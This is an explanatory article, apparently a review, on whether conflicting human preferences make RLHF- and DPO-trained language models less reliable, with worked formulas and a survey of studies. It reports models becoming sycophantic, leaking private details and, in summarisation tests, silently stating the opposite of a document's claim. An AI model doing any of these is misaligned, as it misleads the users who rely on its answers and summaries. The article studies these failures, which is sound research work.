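# Diverse human preferences and the reliability of preference-trained language models

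## What the hypothesis says and how preference training works

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then train it to behave like an assistant. In much of this later training, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model until it favours answers of the preferred kind. Much of chatbots' usefulness comes from this step, but some models are less truthful afterwards, worse at estimating how likely their answers are to be right, or more likely to agree with a stereotype.

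One hypothesis is that preference-trained models develop systematic flaws because the people comparing answers want different things, and training combines their conflicting choices into a single signal. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, imagine a laboratory whose raters in San Francisco call an answer helpful because it is direct, while its raters in Tokyo call the same answer harmful because it is impolite. Collecting labels from both groups makes the training signal noisy, so the laboratory steadies it with a stronger penalty on changes to the model, and the minority view disappears. They offer their framework as a single explanation for preference collapse (a model almost always giving the majority's preferred answer), sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and the amplification of bias. Whether conflict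 between raters can cause all three depends on how training uses each choice.

### From one choice to a changed model

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and the other rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer reads, in full, "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second, but the pair doesn't record why. The rater may have known the right name, or may just have thought the longer answer looked more careful.

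Before learning from this pair, the model has usually gone through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains it to imitate given answers. Comparisons come afterwards, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, developers assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Every answer has an unseen score, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

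$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

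In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer estimates these scores with a separate *reward model*, often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The subscripts stand for winner and loser, so $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose the untrained reward model scores the Zuma answer 0.3 points higher than the Ramaphosa answer, which the rater chose. It then gives the rater's choice a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.85. Training raises the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's, and once it leads by one point, the loss is 0.31.

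Only now does the language model itself change. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts it towards the goal

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, as a set of probabilities over possible answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the starting model, normally the SFT model. $D$ is the collection of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts and over the answers that the model gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones; it is zero if nothing has changed. Beta (β) is the price of moving. So the model should earn a high score without straying too far, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. (Notation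 varies. Liu and colleagues write τ for this weight, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β for its inverse, so that their larger β is the stronger optimisation.)

This goal has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the score, and $Z(x)$ only rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives only two answers, the two presidents, with equal probability, and the Ramaphosa answer scores one point higher. With β = 1, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of 2.7 and the model gives it 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who would choose it under Bradley–Terry. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, so the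 model almost never gives the other answer, although 27% of raters would choose it.

That arithmetic is hard to reconcile with one step in the San Francisco and Tokyo story. A stronger penalty pulls a model back to its starting point, wherever that was, and the majority's answer dominates when the penalty is weak.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula for $\pi^*$ round, so that it expresses the score through the model's own probabilities. When they put that expression into Bradley–Terry, the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancelled, which left a loss that needs only the pairs:

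$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

$D$ is now the collection of preference pairs, and θ stands for the adjustable weights of the model $\pi_\theta$. The ratio on the right is the model's current probability of giving an answer divided by the starting model's probability, and β times its logarithm, written $s_\theta$, is the answer's implied score. At the start of training, the ratio equals one for both answers, so their implied scores are equal and the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of one half. A training step then raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and lowers that of the Zuma answer. The update is stronger for pairs that the implied scores rank wrongly and weakens as the ranking becomes correct. β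 works as before, so at β = 0.1 the odds between the two answers must again shift about 22,000-fold before the implied preference reaches 73%.

None of these formulas includes a term for the rater. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, which they say seldom holds. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is not available to the model that learns from it, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm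 to poorer students.

The example shows why hidden disagreement matters, but it also shows a gap in the hypothesis. A chatbot that neglects the Pell Grant is unfair to a minority, even if it says nothing false or overconfident. The hypothesis needs a further argument to show that serving the majority makes a model less reliable.

### Four meanings of "diversity"

Papers on this subject use the word for at least four things, and they come apart.

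Raters can belong to different groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced *Community Alignment*, a preference dataset with 3,603 raters living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to rely only on their own opinions. Anthropic HH, a much older and heavily used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has about 115 raters, and *MixDPO* (2026) notes that it does not include information about the rater behind each label. Outsiders usually know even less about the raters for commercial models. According to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

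Raters can also disagree on the same pair, whatever group they belong to. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined two datasets in which several people had labelled every pair. They found opposed choices on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which all the raters were indifferent or had only slight preferences.

The hidden context can also be the criterion that raters used, when a dataset mixes more than one. In one part of Anthropic HH, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in another part they chose the less harmful one. Even if one person labeled both parts with perfect consistency, the two sets of labels would favor opposite kinds of answers whenever a dangerous question has a useful answer.

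Finally, "diversity" can refer to the range of subjects in the prompts or the number of different models that wrote the answers. *AIR* (2025) treats the labels, the prompts and the answer pairs as separate components of a dataset, so that researchers can vary one at a time. The hypothesis concerns conflict between groups, between individuals or between criteria, and does not cover variety in prompts or answer sources.

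In practice, it is easy to confuse the effect of who gave the preferences with the effect of what they were asked. PRISM and Community Alignment both recruited a wide range of people, but, as *MixDPO* points out, both also include prompts that invite conflict over values. Training one model on PRISM and another on Anthropic HH therefore changes both the people and the questions.

### Difference, error and shared bias

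People can even give opposite labels to the same pair of answers without wanting different things. One prompt in MultiPref is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other leaves the choice to personal preference in 53. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers and 60 choose the long one.

Of 100 people, 60 may prefer detailed answers and 40 brief ones, and each would make the same choice if asked again next month. *Preference heterogeneity* means stable differences like these in which answers people prefer.

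A 60–40 split could also arise if 20 people read both answers carefully and chose the long one, while the other 80, tired and paid by the item, clicked at random and split evenly. This is *label noise*, meaning labels that fail to record what the rater would prefer on careful reflection. If asked again next month, about half of the 80 would choose differently.

Bradley–Terry scores the long answer higher by log(60/40), about 0.4 points, for both crowds, so all later training is the same. The problem goes beyond this toy case. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal which types of rater a dataset contains, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

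Suppose instead that the extra 300 words are padding, but 90 out of 100 people choose the longer answer because it looks thorough. This is *shared rater bias*, a liking for an irrelevant or harmful feature that most raters have in common. It leaves little disagreement to measure, and the long answer's lead grows to log(90/10), or 2.2 points. Asking the raters again would not expose the fault, because they would make the same choice next month and defend it if asked. Exposing it requires a check against something other than their choices, such as whether the extra words hold any information.

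These numbers are a problem for the hypothesis. Disagreement shrinks the gap between scores, and at a fixed β a smaller gap moves the model less. Simply averaging conflicting preferences should therefore leave the model closer to where it started, whereas a bias that all raters share moves it furthest. If disagreement does harm the model, it must do so less directly. For example, raters' differences may cancel out, leaving a shared weakness, such as the preference for longer responses, as the clearest pattern in the data.

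Real raters are harder to sort than these imaginary ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites an experiment on four language tasks in which people contradicted their own earlier labels about a quarter of the time, so a fair amount of noise is normal. Repeating the question does not settle every case, because raters can be consistent and still be answering different questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes such raters, who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. The paper treats this as a fault in the instructions rather than a difference in values, but for the hypothesis it belongs with mixed criteria.

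### What reliability means and how researchers measure it

Reliability covers several properties that researchers measure separately, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) applied most of the tests below to preference-trained models. The measure of sycophancy follows Shapira and colleagues.

| Dimension | Meaning | A usual measurement |
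|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Giving accurate answers | Share of correct choices on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with four or five options each |
| Sycophancy | Endorsing a user's false belief | Share of answers that agree, on prompts that state or imply such a belief |
| Stereotyping | Accepting sweeping, usually disrespectful beliefs about a group | Share of 1,152 biased statements with which the model agrees |
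| Toxicity | Producing offensive or harmful language | An automatic detector's score for the worst of five continuations of a sentence, averaged over many sentences |
| Privacy | Keeping personal details confidential | Share of 1,800 trials in which the model reveals a detail that the user asked it to protect |
| Machine ethics | Recognising wrong actions | Share of 983 wrong actions that the model fails to identify as wrong |
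| Safety | Declining dangerous requests | Share of harmful requests that the model carries out, often including prompts built to get round its refusals |
| Calibration | Being right as often as its confidence implies | Expected calibration error |

The measures are less independent than they look in the table. The stereotyping test checks whether the model agrees with a statement, so a model that has learned to agree with everything will score as heavily biased. Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains their own stereotyping results. Sycophancy is different from ignorance. A sycophantic model names the right president in response to a neutral question but switches when a user insists on the wrong one, whereas an ignorant model gets the neutral question wrong.

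Calibration needs a formula. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. *Expected calibration error* (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) helped to make standard, measures the departure from that ideal:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The researcher sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by the model's confidence. In each bin $B_m$, acc is the share of correct answers, conf is the average confidence, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 90%, but it gets only 45 right, or 75%. On the other 40 its confidence is 60%, and it gets 24 right, or 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

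*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes ECE as the calibration measure commonly reported in publications, despite known weaknesses. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, shows that the result can change with the number of bins. A useless model can also score perfectly. If 70% of test pictures show cats, a classifier that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. And because the formula takes absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

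### Three claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together three claims, each of which could be true without the next:

1. Reliability falls after preference optimisation, the general name for RLHF, DPO and their relatives.
2. It falls further when preferences are more varied and all else is equal.
3. The fall has the same direction across datasets, models and methods.

The usual experiment measures a model before and after training it on preference pairs. This can support the claim that the model got worse, but it can't show that varied preferences were the cause, because it doesn't separate the effect of the raters' conflicts from the effects of their mistakes, their shared tastes, the choice of β, the loss function and the prompts. Raters who all liked flattery could produce the same drop. Li and colleagues, for instance, tested four models before and after training on Anthropic HH and never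 varied the raters. Even the claim of a decline depends on the right baseline. SFT comes between the original model and preference optimisation, so researchers who compare the final model with the original may blame the raters' choices for harm that SFT caused.

Testing the claim about diverse preferences requires at least two training runs that start from the same SFT model and use the same prompts, answers, number of pairs and β. The labels come from people who agree in one run and people who disagree in the other, with careless mistakes equally common in both. Even with the same β, the model trained on conflicting labels will tend to move less from the SFT model, because those labels produce smaller score gaps. A fair test would also compare the two models at an equal distance from the SFT model.

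Testing the claim about direction requires repeating the experiment with different datasets and measuring each dimension separately. If truthfulness falls with one dataset and rises with another, the flaw is not systematic in the sense that the hypothesis requires. For calibration, researchers have to report whether a model became overconfident or underconfident, because expected calibration error (ECE) alone does not distinguish the two. Even a decline across all datasets would not show that diverse preferences were the cause, since a preference for flattery shared by all raters would also push every model in the same direction.

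## What happens to reliability after preference training

Li and colleagues tested each model before SFT and after preference training, as is usual, but also between the two stages, so their results show at which stage a change appeared. They used four open models: three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion adjustable weights, and Llama-7B. The Pythia models share one design and differ mainly in size. The team included Llama-7B to check that the results weren't specific to Pythia.

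All the training data, about 100,000 pairs, came from Anthropic HH. The researchers first used SFT to train each model to imitate the chosen answers, then made two separate versions of each SFT model, one with PPO (β = 0.05) and one with DPO (β = 0.1). The reward model for PPO matched the human choice on 69% of held-out pairs.

### Five tests and their results

Two of the tests require a yes or no answer. The stereotype test uses 1,152 statements covering 24 groups of people and 16 topics, in three wordings each. Each prompt asks whether the model agrees with one statement and ends with "Between Yes and No, I choose", which the model completes. The machine ethics test describes only wrong actions, such as squinting at another student's paper during an exam, and the model completes the same phrase to say whether the action is wrong.

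On the truthfulness questions, the model has to repeat the correct option. For privacy, the model receives personal details, such as several people's phone numbers, with a warning that they are private, and then a request for one of them. For toxicity, the model continues about 1,200 sentences that tend to provoke offensive text.

These are the averages over the four models and both methods:

| Measure | Change from the original model | Stage at which most of it appeared |
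|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | SFT |
| Truthfulness | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy leakage | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
| Recognition of wrong actions | Improved by 31% | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | No clear change | Slightly up after SFT, down again after PPO and DPO |

The percentages are relative changes. The share of wrong actions that the models missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO, or about 31% fewer misses on average. Similarly, a 25% loss of truthfulness would take a model from 40 correct answers in 100 to 30. Agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% of the statements to over 80%.

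### Most of the damage came before any comparison

SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, averaged over the data. This loss doesn't include the rejected answer $y_l$, so the model learns to imitate the chosen answer $y_w$ without learning which answer it was preferred to.

Li and colleagues' detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers in the training data as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT, which imitates the chosen answers, including the toxic ones. It fell again after PPO and DPO, which learn from the contrast within each pair, where the chosen answer is usually less toxic.

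Most of the loss in truthfulness and most of the rise in stereotyping happened before training began to compare answers. This counts against the hypothesis about conflicting raters, because damage from clashing choices should appear once the comparisons begin. Raters did have some influence on SFT, because their choices decided which answers the model imitated. Li and colleagues did not run SFT on the rejected answers instead, which would show how much that influence mattered. If truthfulness fell just as far, the choices would be irrelevant.

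The privacy results fit the hypothesis better, since leakage grew mostly during PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pairs labelled for helpfulness taught the models to comply with whatever the user had just asked. But the models could have learned this even if the raters had agreed perfectly about helpfulness.

### Tracing the changes to individual pairs

To find out which pairs were responsible, Li and colleagues estimated the *influence* of each one, meaning how much the loss on a test example would change if that pair counted for slightly more in training. Retraining the model once per pair would answer this directly, at an absurd cost. They started instead from a standard approximation:

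$$I(z_i, z'_j) = -\nabla_\theta L(z'_j)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is a training pair, $z'_j$ is a test example and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in which changing the weights θ raises the loss fastest, and $H$, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. When the gradients for the pair and the test example point roughly the same way, training harder on the pair also lowers the loss on the test example, and $I$ is negative. Each test example contrasts what the model wrote before a training stage with what it wrote afterwards, so the calculation identifies the pairs that pushed the model in the direction it moved. Li and colleagues then flipped the sign, divided by the largest value in the dataset so that every score lay between −1 and 1, and averaged over all pairs.

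$H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights. Li and colleagues used a shortcut called DataInf, which works best when training has changed few weights, so they first compressed the change in each layer into a much simpler one. The SFT and DPO losses fit into the formula. PPO's loss doesn't use the pairs directly, so for PPO they analysed the reward model instead of the language model.

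They then looked up the scores of some pairs they had picked by hand as likely to reduce reliability. In one, a user asks how to steal an identity; the chosen answer recommends malware, and the rejected answer asks how the user plans to do it. The pair's ethics scores are negative, so it worked against the general improvement in ethics. In another, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States, and the chosen answer doesn't name one but remarks that there is a lot of candy.

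The average scores are small. For SFT and truthfulness in Pythia-6.9B, the average was 0.021 because a few pairs with large scores accounted for most of the change. This looks more like the effect of a few bad examples than a broad conflict over values, but the scores are divided by the largest one, so a single extreme pair also shrinks all the others.

Li and colleagues propose removing the most harmful pairs, but they didn't test this by removing them and training again. They also justify the approximation by noting that their losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The losses are convex in the scores that a model produces, but the theory needs them to be convex in the neural network's weights, and they aren't. Anthropic HH also doesn't identify its raters, so even a perfect attribution would find the harmful pairs without showing whether people disagreed about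 them.

### Bias, ethics and the habit of saying yes

The largest loss, on stereotypes, and the only clear gain, on ethics, come from nearly the same test. Both prompts end in the same forced choice, but a "yes" counts against the model on stereotypes and in its favour on ethics. A model that always said yes would agree with all 1,152 stereotypes and be scored as recognising all 983 wrong actions.

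Some of the improvement on the ethics test may come from the same drift towards "yes" that appears elsewhere as bias. Adding harmless actions to the test would have exposed this, because a model that always says yes would condemn those too. The drift is probably not the full explanation, since the share of "yes" answers rose by less than 20 percentage points on ethics and by more than 40 on stereotypes.

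The truthfulness test also has a weakness, since a small model can identify the correct answer but fail to repeat it properly. In the example Li and colleagues give, the question is whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, and the model gives the number of the correct option followed by the words of the wrong one.

The measurements still show that these models became more compliant and did worse on a standard test of truthfulness, and the stereotyping result held for all four. But the experiment used one dataset and one pool of raters, so it can't link the losses to diverse preferences. The models are also small and old, though Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger ones because earlier research had found that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy.

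### The same data, with truthfulness going up

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also trained a model on Anthropic HH and got the opposite result. They started with Tulu 2 13B, an SFT model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used DPO to train it separately on each of 14 preference datasets. With Anthropic HH, truthfulness rose from 56.6% to 65.6%. It also rose with 11 of the other datasets, though by only 0.1 points with one of them, and fell slightly with two. The largest gain, to 69.3%, came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 did the rating.

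Li and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for DPO, while Ivison and colleagues used 0.01. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point, so stronger optimisation can't explain why Li and colleagues saw a loss.

Both teams used questions from TruthfulQA, but Ivison and colleagues let the model write its own answer, and two trained classifiers judged whether the answer was both true and informative. A model can therefore score higher by explaining itself more carefully. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, all 14 models stayed within a point of the SFT model. Preference training apparently taught the models no new facts but changed how they used the facts they had, or perhaps how convincing their answers looked to the classifiers.

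The SFT stage also differed, and this may matter more. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Tulu 2's SFT data as about 326,000 examples from a mixture of sources, including hand-picked answers and many written by GPT-4. SFT on these examples raised the truthfulness of Llama 2 13B from 32.7% to 56.6%. Li and colleagues trained their models to imitate the chosen answers in Anthropic HH, including the one about candy. An answer can win its comparison and still be a poor one to copy. This is a simpler explanation for the models' early loss of truthfulness than conflict between raters, although no one has trained the same model on each set of SFT data and compared the results on the same test.

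In one experiment with Tulu 2, the amount of data and the algorithm could each determine whether truthfulness rose or fell, even when the preferences came from the same source. DPO on 500,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange raised truthfulness to 67.4%. DPO on a random 60,908 of those pairs left it at 56.2%, slightly below where it started, and PPO on the same smaller set lowered it to 54.2%. Across five datasets, truthfulness was on average 2.5 points lower after PPO than after DPO.

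### Two kinds of racial bias

Li and colleagues saw explicit agreement with stereotypes more than double, but it can also fall. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the original Llama 3 70B with Meta's finished assistant version, using 9,232 prompts about Black and white people. Some prompts asked directly whether the model agreed that one group is linked with something, such as revolvers. The rate of biased answers fell from 49.6% in the original model to 8.1% in the assistant.

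Other prompts tested the same link indirectly, by telling the model to pair the words "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". The original model paired "black" with the negative item 64.1% of the time and the assistant did so 91.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random pairing. One round of training had almost removed the bias on the direct test but made it much worse on the indirect one.

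Sun and colleagues traced this to how the model represents the two words. In the word-pairing task, the assistant version treated "black" and "white" as colours, so it didn't apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the biased share dropped to 38.5%. They also tested the explanation on the smaller Llama 3 8B, where inserting the internal activity for the racial sense of the words cut the bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. This explanation doesn't involve disagreement among raters. The comparison covers all of Meta's later training at once, so it can't show how much of the change came from preference pairs.

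Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the training themselves, again with Anthropic HH. Their measure of covert bias never mentions race. They took tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, put each into a sentence such as "He says '…'. He is", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with a given trait. The association score for a trait $t$ is

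$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is a tweet in African American English and $y_i$ is its counterpart. Zero means that dialect makes no difference, and a positive score ties the trait to African American English.

The original Llama 3 8B linked both very flattering and very unflattering traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard English. It still did so after DPO and after two related methods, ORPO and RLOO. More rounds of training, two other preference datasets, and switching the starting model to Mistral 7B made little difference. With DPO alone, scores shifted by 0.175 on average, which makes a trait about 19% more likely after African American English relative to Standard English. When SFT came first, the shift was only 0.053. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT makes existing biases harder to change.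 Overt bias, which they measured by naming the racial group, changed more, but those scores were much noisier.

An earlier abstract of *Aligning to What?* reported that, in most cases, RLHF had either worsened both kinds of bias or left them roughly unchanged. The full paper is milder and describes the changes as marginal. The study used LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might have moved the biases further. The study is evidence that preference training failed to repair an existing bias, not that it created one.

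### Tulu 2: more trustworthy and more sycophantic

Sometimes the same training improves one dimension and damages another. In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Two AI judges marked each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a statistical model corrected for the strictness of each judge and the difficulty of each question and criterion. The resulting scores are in logits, the logarithms of odds.

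"Trustworthiness" here means admitting uncertainty and suggesting that the user check, rather than confidently making things up. It rose by 2.5 logits, so the odds of meeting a given criterion became about 12 times as high. Resistance to sycophancy fell by 0.84 logits, which cut the odds of meeting a given criterion by more than half. Empathy rose and creativity fell. A model can evidently become more trustworthy in this sense while also giving in more readily to a user who is wrong.

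Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to training for helpfulness and harmlessness. But the model they tested was not trained on Anthropic HH. Ivison and colleagues, who built it in 2023, report that its preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose the better answers. The model therefore became more sycophantic without training on labels from people with conflicting tastes. GPT-4 may have absorbed some human disagreement from its own training, but that is very different from training a model on the judgments of the raters in San Francisco and Tokyo.

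The DPO model's gain in trustworthiness may be partly due to overlap between its training data and the test questions. UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, so the 2023 paper left TruthfulQA out when it assessed models trained on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues, however, drew some of their questions from TruthfulQA. Overlap is less of a concern for the truthfulness gains in the later work by Ivison and colleagues, which used a version of UltraFeedback without those prompts, or for the gains from Anthropic HH, which is a separate dataset.

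### Newer models and silent corrections

To test each training stage of recent models, researchers rely on projects that publish intermediate versions. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, used two such projects, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. They asked the models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which matched the model's belief in one and contradicted it in the other. A good summary reports the claim either way. The researchers measured how much more often a model reported the claim faithfully when it matched the model's belief than when it contradicted it.

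| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

Here the preference stage caused most of the decline in reliability, whereas Li and colleagues found the reverse for truthfulness and stereotyping. On documents about health, science and social bias, Tulu 3 70B gave a faithful summary 90.9% of the time after SFT and 36.3% after DPO. The kind of failure also changed. In 46.9% of cases, the DPO model reported the opposite of what the document claimed, without telling the reader. A final training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced the 8B model's gap to 23.2 points but did not reduce the 70B model's.

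Zahraei and colleagues think that the preference pairs had marked faithful summaries of false or offensive claims as the worse answers. If so, the error came from applying a consistent preference for harmless text to a task where it doesn't belong, and it could have arisen without any disagreement among raters. The error also differs from sycophancy, in which a model gives up accuracy to agree with the user. These models instead departed from the user's document in favor of claims they treated as true, which a test of truthfulness could easily count as an improvement.

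### Toxicity and safety follow the data

The 2023 Tulu 2 models became less toxic after DPO at all three sizes. At 7B, the share of toxic answers to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 7.0% to 0.5%. But when Ivison and colleagues trained Tulu 2 13B on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. They suspect that the visitors preferred more toxic answers. Training on Anthropic HH instead raised the score to 93.1.

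The effect of preference training also depends on the starting model. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, applied DPO to two versions of Mistral 7B using the same preference pairs, labelled for harmlessness. On a scale where higher means less toxic, the version already trained to follow instructions improved from 1.3 to 3.5, while the base version fell from 1.3 to −3.7.

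Thakkar and colleagues also mixed two criteria, which comes closer to the hypothesis than anything else here. The instruction-following model scored 2.2 when trained on helpfulness pairs alone, but about zero when trained on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together, which was worse than with either set alone and worse than before training. They suggest that the mixture contained conflicting answers to similar prompts. The effect was less general than they imply. On MMLU, the mixture scored between the two separate sets, and in the raw model it produced almost the same toxicity score as helpfulness pairs alone. The conflict was also between two instructions to raters, so it provides little evidence about raters who differ from one another.

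Losses of this kind can also occur without training on human preferences. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a model trained with rewards for good reasoning had a toxicity rate of 31.4%, compared with 17.7% for the ordinary instruction-following version. It also produced more stereotyping.

The table below shows the results for the main dimensions of reliability. Calibration can also get worse, but Li and colleagues did not include it in their five tests.

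| Dimension | Direction after preference training | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Down in Li and colleagues, mostly during SFT; usually up in Ivison and colleagues | Low: the sign changes with the test, the SFT data, the number of pairs and the algorithm |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Down in Wang and colleagues | One pair of 7B models, with preferences from an AI rater |
| Explicit stereotyping | Up in Li and colleagues, mostly during SFT; down in Sun and colleagues | Low: opposite results on similar questions |
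| Covert racial bias | Up in Sun and colleagues; little change in Barnhart and colleagues | Moderate: neither study found a clear reduction |
| Toxicity and safety | Better, worse or unchanged | Low: depends on the preference data and the starting model |
| Privacy | Worse in Li and colleagues, mostly during PPO and DPO | Found in one study with one dataset |
| Machine ethics | Better in Li and colleagues | Found in one study, where saying "yes" more often would also raise the score |
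| Faithful summarising | Worse in Zahraei and colleagues, mostly during DPO | High: the gap more than doubled after DPO in Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 70B and OLMo 3 7B |

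## The case that conflicting preferences are the cause

When people want different things, any single model has to give some of them an answer they like less. The hypothesis would therefore still apply even if every rater read every answer with full attention. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling people's choices produces a model for an "average user" who is not much like any real person.

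The case is stronger if standard training also handles conflicting preferences worse than it needs to, and there are two reasons to think it does. The model can end up giving the answer that a narrow majority prefers almost every time, and the training data don't include how much an answer matters to the people on either side.

### How a narrow majority takes over

Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits their choices must satisfy $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = p$, so A leads by $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ points. The best model π* multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

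$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds among raters are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1 the formula raises them to the tenth power, which is about 58. A model that started out giving both answers equally often now gives A about 98% of the time. The same calculation for other majorities, again with even starting odds, gives these shares:

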